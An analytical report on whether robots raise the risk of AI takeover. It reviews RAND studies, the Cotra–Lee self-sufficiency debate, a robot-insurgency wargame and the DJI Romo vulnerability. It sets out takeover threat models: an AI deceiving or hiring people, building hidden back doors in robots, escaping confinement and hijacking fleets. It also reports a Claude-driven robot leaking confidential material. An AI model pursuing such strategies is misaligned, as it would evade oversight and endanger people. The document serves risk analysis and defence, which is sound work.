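Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, which he says would lower the risk of extinction from AI or any other cause. He also supports research on AI safety, arguing that it would reduce smaller and more certain harms too. The Observatory calls RAND's position "wait and see", which seems unfair given these recommendations.

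Its complaint is stronger on pausing AI development. Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people value the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. But a pause would only delay most of those benefits, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. The study gives no probability of catastrophe, so it can't show whether a pause is justified.

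Guarding access can be justified without estimating the probability of an AI attack separately. Securing a chemical plant against takeover protects it from a superintelligence's accomplices, terrorists and dishonest employees, although the superintelligence would presumably be the best at finding a way in. Suppose, using invented figures, that over thirty years an AI has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack of this sort and people acting without AI have a 2% chance. Halving every attacker's chance of gaining control of the necessary systems would lower the total by 1.5 percentage points, while halving the chance that an AI wanted to attack would lower it by only 0.5. The second measure could still be better value if it cost less than a third as much.

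Guards, locks and passwords do little good if a government lets an AI make launch decisions, so limits on what people may delegate to AI are needed too. These protections would have to be in place early, because an AI that had already taken control could order the guards to leave. Before then, they would also hinder the Observatory's conqueror, which needs some force to threaten people with.

RAND's study supports putting more effort into physical access, but its list of capabilities puts launch systems, biological laboratories and chemical plants ahead of cars and delivery robots. Robots would become a higher priority as they became able to work in those places or to keep an AI's power supply running without people.

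## The dispute over whether an AI needs robots

Researchers disagree about how soon machines could keep an AI running without people. They also disagree about whether a hostile AI would need robots, since it might persuade or pay people to do physical work for it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee argue mostly about timing. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks AIs will probably be able to do without people within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

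### What self-sufficiency would take

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To keep growing, the AIs would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

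If people died while they were still building and repairing the power stations, even AIs clever enough to take over the work might not have time to make the robots they needed. Cotra doesn't expect AIs to depend on people for long, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own production. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once the AIs were capable enough.

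She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee says 20 years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him. He gives it a less than 10% chance of happening by then and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still do key physical tasks. Her forecast is for when AIs could outlive humanity, and a takeover could come earlier.

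Lee expects a long wait for robots because he has seen machines that already worked well spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university that used Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the hardware needed no major breakthrough, Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins slowed their spread. Even after someone builds a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

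Lee's example of lunch delivery may not apply well to chip factories. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that the financial reasons to automate a plant at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, look much stronger. Lee wasn't sure, because he doubted that a plant would run much faster without people. His example probably applies better to the less profitable parts of the supply chain, which a self-sufficient AI would also need.

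### The last one per cent of the work

Lee expects people and robots to go on working together, because a simple machine that does 90% of a job is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid that does all of it. Somebody still has to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the machine. His other examples of physical work are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and wriggling through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are also spread across the world, so if the AI needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine there.

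Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people. Lee said no. He first suggested tens of millions, then said he didn't know the exact number. A crude calculation shows why the number could stay high. If machines did 99% of the work that a billion people do now, the remaining 1% would still occupy ten million people. Distance would raise the number because one person can't cover ten mines on different continents.

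Lee thinks a weaker milestone will come a decade or more earlier, when an AI could make all the high-level decisions and direct people wearing cameras and earpieces. This would need no great advance in robotics, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Know-how is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know things nobody wrote down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replied that companies would train AIs on this kind of work because it pays. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

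Cotra's first reply is convincing for chip plants, which are short of skilled staff and can't keep up with demand. Collier noted that it is weaker for the thousands of companies that supply those plants, because it may not be worthwhile to train an AI for each of their jobs. Cotra responds that she expects one broadly trained robotics system to learn many physical tasks together, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing. If that doesn't happen, her ten-year forecast looks much too short, at least for the route through robots.

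### Hands, brains and worn-out elbows

Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. If she's right, better software could make existing robots much more capable almost at once, so the number already in use would matter a lot.

Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too, and figures in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* support him. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the world's most advanced five-fingered robotic hand, can carry 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the article's two robotic examples have 17 and 94 sensors. Software can't supply strength or a sense of touch that the hardware lacks. Designing better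 hardware also takes physical trials, because simulations can't perfectly predict how an artificial skin will survive a month of hard use.

According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, a division of the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has launched a robotic hand with touch sensing over its entire surface. The division has made more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. It is unclear how sensitive or durable the new hand is.

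A reader of the Inference article objected that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same without years of robotics research. The reader remembered an old video of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table. This is a good argument that existing robot hardware can do more than its software allows, but a video of housework is weak evidence that robots could maintain a power station for years.

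Durability may therefore be the harder problem. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. He says an AI could keep replacing such robots if it needed only a thousand, but not if it needed tens of millions. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

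### Five million robots, but few humanoids

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes the most widely used robot counts. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* covers industrial robots, and its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* covers most of the rest. The last row comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reported in People's Daily's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

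| Type of robot | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | 2025 |
| New industrial robots | More than 600,000 | 2025 |
| Professional service robots sold | Almost 250,000 | 2025 |
| Consumer robots sold | Almost 34.2 million | 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids sold for professional use | About 7,000 | 2025 |
| Humanoids shipped | About 19,100 | First half of 2026 |

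The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals may be higher. The humanoid counts also differ in scope. IFR's count includes only robots taller than 140 cm and, as The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains, excludes consumer and military models. The manufacturers' claims are also not fully consistent. AgiBot reports 9,700 shipments in the first half of 2026 and a market share of just over 43%, which implies a market of about 22,500 robots, not 19,100.

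Very few of the world's robots could replace a maintenance worker. Industrial robots mostly stay in one place, and most consumer robots do a single household chore. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, according to the secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing single humanoids or tens of them. Most current uses are specialised, and a person often has to control the robot remotely.

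In the fleet scenario, a hostile controller that only wants to cause damage or spy on people already has tens of millions of machines to choose from. A self-sufficient AI would need machines that could keep its data centres running after everybody has died. There are perhaps a few tens of thousands of candidates for that work, and they aren't good enough yet.

### If robots built robots

Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were 272% higher than a year earlier. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech grew even faster. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) reports that it sold 921 full-size humanoids, and *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), a Russian report on the same results, puts the increase at nearly twentyfold, which implies sales of about 45 in the same months of 2025. Its larger rival Unitree grew more slowly. The Standard's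 *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1* (2026) reports a 48.5% rise in revenue, and Unitree attributed the slowdown partly to cooler enthusiasm in the industry and stronger competition.

Growth could be much faster if robots built the factories that made more robots. Davidson and MacAskill call this an "industrial explosion" in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Both work at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In the first of their three phases, AIs direct human workers. Autonomous machines then replicate themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. They discuss a case for industry doubling every week, along with the limits natural resources would impose.

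In a simple projection, the time annual humanoid shipments would take to reach 100 million depends heavily on the growth rate. The projection starts from 38,200 a year, twice the shipments of the first half of 2026.

| Growth | Basis | Time to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48.5% a year | Unitree's revenue | About 20 years |
| Doubling every year | A hypothetical case from Cotra | About 11 years |
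| 272% a year | Humanoid shipments in early 2026 | About 6 years |
| Doubling every week | The fastest industrial explosion | About 11 weeks |

These are not forecasts, since revenue isn't the same as units sold and very high growth from a small base rarely lasts. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 already looks too high, because second-half shipments would have to be nearly four times those of the first half. Still, Lee and Cotra could each find a growth rate in current data that roughly fits their forecast. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think anyone can predict when robots will become reliable enough for people to want 100 million of them.

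The weekly figure depends on an economy that doesn't exist yet. In Davidson and MacAskill's first phase, people still do the physical work, as they do in Lee's example with the earpieces. A hostile AI would need a lot of human cooperation to start an industrial explosion. It might get that cooperation easily if nobody knew it was hostile, because the factories would make their owners rich.

### Acting through people

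Some researchers think a hostile AI could manage without robots, at least until it had taken over. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* An AI that can talk to users or reach the internet can get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people, much as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The site suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

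The examples show that people will do small things because of a machine, such as going to a parade, but none of these people had to do months of skilled work in secret. In 2026, one of the agents that got online could not raise the money for a phone number. A superintelligence would be far better at recruiting people, but these examples can't show how much better.

Holden Karnofsky's argument depends less on extraordinary intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that a company develops an AI able to do anything a remote worker can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

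If, for illustration, training took 10^30 calculations and running one copy took 10^14 a second, each copy would use about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year. The computation used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares his own estimate of the number of copies with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

These copies could earn money, hire or deceive human allies, and have them rent property where the AIs could operate safely, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". From there the AIs could design weapons, build robots, or work with manufacturers to hide back doors in robots meant for other customers. He thinks the AIs would probably find a way to protect themselves from shutdown, and compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

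The comparison makes a large number of AIs sound alarming without explaining how they would turn computer work into physical force. Sceptics of takeover stories argue that this would be slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, even though its engineers had factories, materials and a government's support. An AI would need all of these too, and while it relied on money, the authorities could freeze its accounts. If it used a human front man, he would have power over it because its followers would be loyal to him.

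Some of those fifteen years were presumably spent thinking, which AIs could do much faster, but testing and construction are harder to speed up. The objection is strongest against an AI that has to invent and build a new weapon in secret, and much weaker if the machines already exist and the AI only has to take control of them. Karnofsky expects AIs to end up operating large numbers of robots and weapons because people will profit from letting them, although he doesn't think a takeover requires this.

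In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin distinguishes three outcomes that arguments about takeover often conflate. He writes that an AI could kill everybody, and itself, without robots. It could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people. But to rule a world without humans, it would need robotic infrastructure that doesn't depend on them.

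Turchin thinks microscopic self-replicating machines would suit such an AI best, because it could build them quickly and in secret. He also describes another route for readers who find that far-fetched. The AI first takes over one country through people it controls. Over about a year, it builds an industry there in which robots make more robots, much of it underground. It then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. Chip factories are the main difficulty. The country is also most vulnerable while the industry is growing, because other governments may notice and bomb it. One year seems very short, since Turchin himself says the industry has to approach the size of the world economy.

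He says the AI might not need to build anything so conspicuous if every household already owned a robot, because the infrastructure would be in place before the takeover began.

### How much risk robots would add

The LessWrong question *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* describes a world where robots fill factories and homes before anybody develops AGI. A superintelligence could control these robots and use them to protect its data centres. But it might have so many other ways to take over that robots would hardly change the total risk. The questioner had "found scarcely anything" on the subject. Writers such as Bostrom argued that AI could take over without robots, but didn't discuss how much robots would add to the risk. Nobody seems to have posted an answer.

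The reading list *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* also describes a shortage of research, naming a RAND paper as one of the few pieces on the strategic implications. RAND argues that putting AGI into mobile, dexterous robots would increase the risk to national security, although the benefits would probably outweigh the risks in many contexts. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that most work on the weaknesses of intelligent robots concerns failed tasks or immediate injuries. They think that combining the most advanced AI models with powerful general-purpose bodies brings risks that go far beyond these. Both papers support the idea that robots add to the risk, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

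The answer depends on how well a takeover would work without robots. Suppose that a superintelligence has some chance of attempting one, and that an attempt has some chance of succeeding. The total risk is the product of the two. **The figures below are invented.**

| Assumption | Chance of an attempt | Success without robots | Success with robots | Risk added by robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other routes nearly always work | 20% | 90% | 95% | 1 percentage point |
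| Other routes usually fail | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8 percentage points |
| Other routes usually fail, and robots encourage an attempt | 20% without robots, 30% with them | 10% | 50% | 13 percentage points |

In the first row, adding robots raises the total risk only from 18% to 19%. If the concern is the risk of a takeover, the people most afraid of a superintelligence therefore have the least reason to worry about robots in particular. Someone who agrees with the sceptics about the other routes would start from a much lower total, 2%, but should worry far more about adding robots.

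The last row covers an effect that the LessWrong question leaves out. If robots could maintain an AI's power supply, the AI would no longer depend on people and would have one less reason not to attack them. Robots could therefore make an attack more likely to happen, as well as more likely to succeed. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, this would raise P6, the probability that nothing deters the AI.

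An AI that had taken over might also still need to keep people alive if it had no robots. A funder who considers permanent rule by a machine as bad as extinction can ignore this possibility, but it could be the main reason to care about robots for a funder who thinks survivors might someday regain control.

Timing matters as much as these probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares note on their website that the longer AIs take to become intelligent, the more robots will already be available to them. If a superintelligence arrived within a few years, there would be few useful humanoids, and it would have to start with people, money and computer networks. Safety money would then do more good if spent on confining the AI, checking whom it contacts and guarding laboratories. If the superintelligence arrived in thirty years, when millions of durable robots were in service, securing those robots would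 deserve much more of the budget, unless the AI could easily win without them. On the 2026 figures, the world is still much closer to the first case, but security built into a robot's design takes years to reach every machine in use.

To tell when the balance is shifting, Cotra suggests mapping everything that goes into producing and running AI, then tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She guesses that tens of millions of people are still necessary. By her reasoning, robots would become dangerous well before they could replace every worker, because once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more practical.

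## RAND's scenario of hijacked robots

Robots could do a lot of harm long before they could keep a power station running. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how somebody might turn robots against their owners. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, also led RAND's study of extinction. The paper covers the cars, drones, and household and business robots that Americans buy for ordinary use, but not robots that a hostile country builds and sends to war.

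RAND's researchers call the danger a "robotics insider threat", because a hijacked robot is already in the home, the office or the port. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they think existing security practices could reduce much of the danger if applied properly. They worry most about a future robot that moves easily, has skilful hands and carries a computer powerful enough to run an AGI.

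### A software update away

An intruder who takes over simple machines has to tell each one what to do. Robots with an AGI on board could carry out a general order "with intelligent autonomy", as Vermeer and colleagues put it. Stopping ambulances from leaving, for example, would require different manoeuvres at every hospital, and each robot could work out its own.

The robots would already be in place, so an attacker would only have to replace or redirect their software, which is what RAND means by "a software update away".

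A hijacked robot could travel to its target. With dexterous hands, it could also open doors, use tools and load a vehicle, none of which a hijacked car can do. With onboard computing, it could keep working after losing its connection, so switching off the manufacturer's servers would no longer end the attack.

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to put a robot's computing on board, since a remote connection can be slow or drop out. Driverless cars already plan their driving locally for this reason, according to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit. The institute expects onboard computing to make robots harder to protect from hackers than a chatbot that runs on its developer's secure servers.

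Progress towards this combination is uneven. According to the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, down from more than two and a half hours the year before. It followed a pre-mapped route in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. Robots' hands and judgement are further behind. A Stanford University review of emerging technologies reports that robots excel in predictable conditions and that people keep the advantage elsewhere. The general-purpose AI models that control robots have published success rates of around 80 to 90% in controlled tests, and the Physical AI Safety Institute says today's best AI systems could more easily get people to do physical work for them than control a robot. RAND's worst case therefore depends on robots that don't exist yet, although hijacking a car doesn't require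 robotic hands or an AGI.

### From stalking to war

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible attacks by who controls the robots and how much harm they do.

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
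| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individuals | Stalking, threats to families, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

RAND's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways so that emergency services can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be in danger from blast, fire or chemicals. The attack also disrupts a third of the country's container shipping and damages a significant part of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum. Repairs could be slow, because robots might have replaced many of the people trained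 to do them.

Vermeer and colleagues don't address two difficulties with this example. One shared flaw would usually give an attacker control of machines from one manufacturer, or from several that use the same component, but this attack needs drones, trucks and locomotives, probably from different makers, all on the same day. It also needs a large quantity of explosives, and they don't explain where these come from. A hostile state could probably solve both problems. A gang with one stolen password could not solve the first, but an AGI might, since Vermeer and colleagues suggest it could make it practical to hack many physical systems at once.

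Even this attack would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Vermeer and colleagues write that the worst cases could threaten the security of the United States and "possibly humanity", but they do not explain how a burning port could lead to the end of civilisation. They also give no probabilities for the attacks in the table.

A state whose manufacturers built the robots would not have to break into them, because it could order those manufacturers to send the update. Vermeer and colleagues worry about China for this reason, and China's lead has grown since they wrote. People's Daily reported that China accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. A country that buys these robots now may find it hard to change suppliers later.

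### Safe design, security and law

RAND's proposed defence has three layers, drawn as a pyramid. Safe design is at the bottom. A robot that malfunctions should go somewhere harmless, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road, and people should monitor hazardous work at the crucial points. Security comes next, and covers physical tampering as well as hacking. At the top are law and regulation, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and outright bans. Vermeer and colleagues suggest nine sample policies, which fall roughly into four groups:

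- Keep AGI away from the controls. Mobile robots would use narrower AI for navigation and tasks, and no AGI could write or download control software without a person's direct approval.
- Close the wireless route. Robots would accept signals only from authorised sources, and would take software updates only by cable, while parked at an authorised charging station.
- Limit speed, range of motion and force, so that a gardening robot, for example, can't hit anybody hard.
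- Give people ways to intervene. Robots would have an encrypted link to a human controller, receivers for signals that keep them away from places such as refineries, safe ways to shut down, and a beacon that announces their location and status.

The rule about cables would slow an attack. Suppose a million robots each dock once a day, at evenly spread times. A malicious update would reach about 42,000 of them an hour, so a manufacturer that noticed within two hours could protect more than nine tenths of the fleet. But an attacker could write the update to do nothing until every robot had it. Anybody who stole the controllers' credentials could also use the emergency link to direct the robots.

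Limiting what a robot can do is more dependable, because a hacker who changes a vacuum cleaner's software still can't give it hands. Vermeer and colleagues borrow the principle from computer security that a machine should have only the functions its job requires. They would also vary the rules by place, allowing a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices but not in the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved.

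This advice conflicts with the main attraction of humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues admit that the capabilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker, and that few if any broad restrictions would avoid economic costs. They also see practical problems with bans. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Malicious builders would ignore it, law-abiding ones might follow its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors could struggle to check so many machines.

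They still want governments to start now, because designs and standards are cheap to change before millions of robots are in use. They point to the Federal Aviation Administration and other bodies that oversee American air travel as a partial model. Their case for starting early is convincing for measures such as shutdown modes and secure updates, which cost little and would also help with ordinary faults. It's harder to imagine a government banning AGI from robots if its rivals are selling robots that have it.

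### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

RAND also simulated a crisis of this kind with people who might have to handle one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in the spring of 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the players in one run were officials, while nine of the twelve in another were junior analysts.

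The scenario begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. It has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. Similar reports are arriving from the rest of the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess might start a war with a country whose help it needed. The players looked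 for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous machines.

A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anybody, and their motives are unknown.

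In all four runs, players now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and that a back channel set up beforehand would help. They also wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to organise a response. Players also asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology, because without it they had no idea what to offer the agents or threaten them with.

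Every group wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected but doubted that the government could do it. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because a software switch might not work on a compromised one. Two groups also discussed what the public should do. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

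### What a two-hour game can show

RAND uses games like this to find out what a decision depends on when nobody yet understands the problem well. The exercise is reasonable evidence about gaps in preparation. Four separate groups, some including people who had held senior posts, all doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, so somebody should probably check whether it could.

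The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers chose the death toll, the culprit and how far the agents had spread. Smith and colleagues say they leaned towards loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread around the world.

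The players also learned from the script who was responsible, which was the hardest question. Real officials may never get such a clear answer, and they can wrongly suspect an AI, as happened after the November outages.

RAND ran this exercise only four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in the same series that had ten runs and 119 participants. More runs would show whether the players' reactions were typical, but to find out how the robots affected those reactions, RAND would need to give some groups the same crisis without any robots. Most of what the players asked for, including faster attribution, secure communications and backups, would be just as useful against a purely digital attack. RAND plans to repeat the exercise with some of the missing capabilities supplied, which should help a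 funder judge which ones are worth buying.

### Calls for research on robot safety

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, consider a wider range of dangers from AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world. They divide the risks into physical, informational, economic and social, and include spying, lost jobs and unhealthy attachments to machines as well as hijacked robots. They find that American, British and EU rules cover some of the physical risks, especially from cars, drones and industrial machines. But nobody has a suitable way to certify a robot that can enter almost any building and do many kinds of work. They propose compulsory safety tests before such robots go into use, with stricter tests for riskier uses, and clearer rules about who is liable when different companies supply the body and the AI model.

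Making language models safe may not be enough to make the robots they control safe. Perlo and colleagues accept that the two sets of risks overlap considerably, but argue that a robot can injure people in ways that a purely virtual system can't. There is also some evidence that safety training doesn't carry over well from text to robots. In a demonstration cited by the Physical AI Safety Institute, a Claude model steering a robot photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. One demonstration doesn't show how common such failures are.

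Perlo and colleagues also say the risk is less urgent because robots have limited battery life, onboard processing power and range of motion, which gives designers time to make them safer. They warn that this time could shrink if AI systems start to design and test the hardware.

In their 2026 call for research on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt and colleagues focus on what happens after a robot goes wrong. A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but withdrawing a faulty robot may require sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes, which slows the response. A permanent network connection would speed this up but also give hijackers a way in. RAND's proposals involve the same trade-off, since they restrict wireless signals but also require several kinds of wireless receiver.

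Alt and colleagues also fear that robots could remove their own hardware safeguards or build copies of themselves. They are starting a research lab, Convergent Robotics, to look for such failures by attacking real robots in realistic tests. This seems sensible, because almost everything written about the larger dangers is speculation. In the talk *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, Alt likewise suggested that a shortage of empirical evidence holds the subject back.

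The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build general-purpose AI models for robots or the humanoids that use them, and says dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". The institute is asking for donations, so it has an interest in making this work look underfunded. Its claim is also about research on the AI models, and probably leaves out what manufacturers spend on protecting their servers and updates. If so, a funder can learn little from the comparison about whether security against hijacking is neglected.

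### When the hijacker is an escaped AI

Vermeer and colleagues name a "rogue AGI agent" among the adversaries who might exploit a flaw shared by many robots. A confined superintelligence and a hijacked fleet could therefore be two stages of one catastrophe. The AI would escape, spread through computer networks, find the flaw and take over the robots, gaining a means of acting physically that it lacked in the box. Smith and colleagues based their exercise on a similar link, reasoning that a rogue AGI would at first have to act through computer systems. A RAND witness had already described an AGI that could "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace (The Washington Times, 2025).

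An AI may not be confined in the first place. The most dangerous robot RAND describes carries an AGI that its manufacturer installed, and an AI that controls its own arms and legs is hardly confined. A fleet of such robots would also be a large collection of powerful computers. Besides using the robots as weapons, an escaped AI might be able to run copies of itself on them after people had shut down its data centre.

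*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts confining an AI at its source with protecting its potential targets. Effective protection would also stop a criminal, a government or a company that had an obedient superintelligence, which confinement would not. But defenders have to protect many targets, and a capable attacker can look for the weakest.

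The overlap makes it easy to count the same danger twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that over thirty years an escaped AI has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that it would use hijacked robots in half of those cases. People have a 3% chance of causing one with hijacked robots, and the two never happen together. Counting every AI escape under confinement and every hijacking under fleets gives 4% and 5%, or 9% in total. The true total is 7%, because the 2% chance of a catastrophe in which an escaped AI uses hijacked robots was counted twice.

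Perfect confinement would remove 4 percentage points of this risk. Perfect fleet security would remove 5 if an AI that couldn't get robots gave up, but only 3 if it always found another method. The two would be equally valuable if the AI found another method half the time, so the choice between them depends on whether an AI needs robots, which is disputed.

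## Security flaws that exposed whole robot fleets

RAND's scenario depends on somebody gaining control of thousands of robots at once. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a man in Barcelona who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, came close to doing this by accident. He had bought a Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner from the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI, and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. When his home-made app connected to DJI's servers, it began receiving data from thousands of other people's vacuums as well as his own.

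### One token, thousands of vacuum cleaners

The Verge broke the story on 14 February, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints its report. During a live demonstration, the reporter watched Azdoufal's laptop catalogue 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes and collect more than 100,000 of their messages. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, and including them brought the total to over 10,000 devices. Fortune (2026) rounds the 6,700 vacuums up to nearly 7,000.

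The reporter gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's Romo to check that the robots were real. Azdoufal, who was in another country, could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he soon had an accurate floor plan of the home.

A vacuum with a phone app normally exchanges messages with its owner through the manufacturer's server. Each robot's messages go into a separate channel, and the app identifies its user with a token, a secret code that works like a password. DJI's server checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine, but not that the channels he requested belonged to him. According to DroneXL (2026), anyone with a valid token could read the traffic from every device on the network.

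DJI said in its defence that the robots had always encrypted their messages to the server. Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading messages in transit, but Azdoufal was connected to the server as a legitimate customer. The flaw was in the server, so it exposed every home connected to it, whereas breaking into a single vacuum would have exposed only one.

How much Azdoufal could have done with the robots is less certain. He says he could drive them and use their cameras and microphones, and that he tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked this access by the day of the demonstration, 10 February, so the reporter saw him collect data from thousands of vacuums but not move any. DJI admits that the flaw could in theory have let strangers watch live video.

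DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, but Azdoufal doubts this. It released a patch on 8 February, which missed some of its servers, and another on 10 February. That day, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, the reporter watched thousands of robots appear on a map. By the next morning, Azdoufal could no longer reach any of them. Owners didn't have to do anything, because DJI could make the repair centrally.

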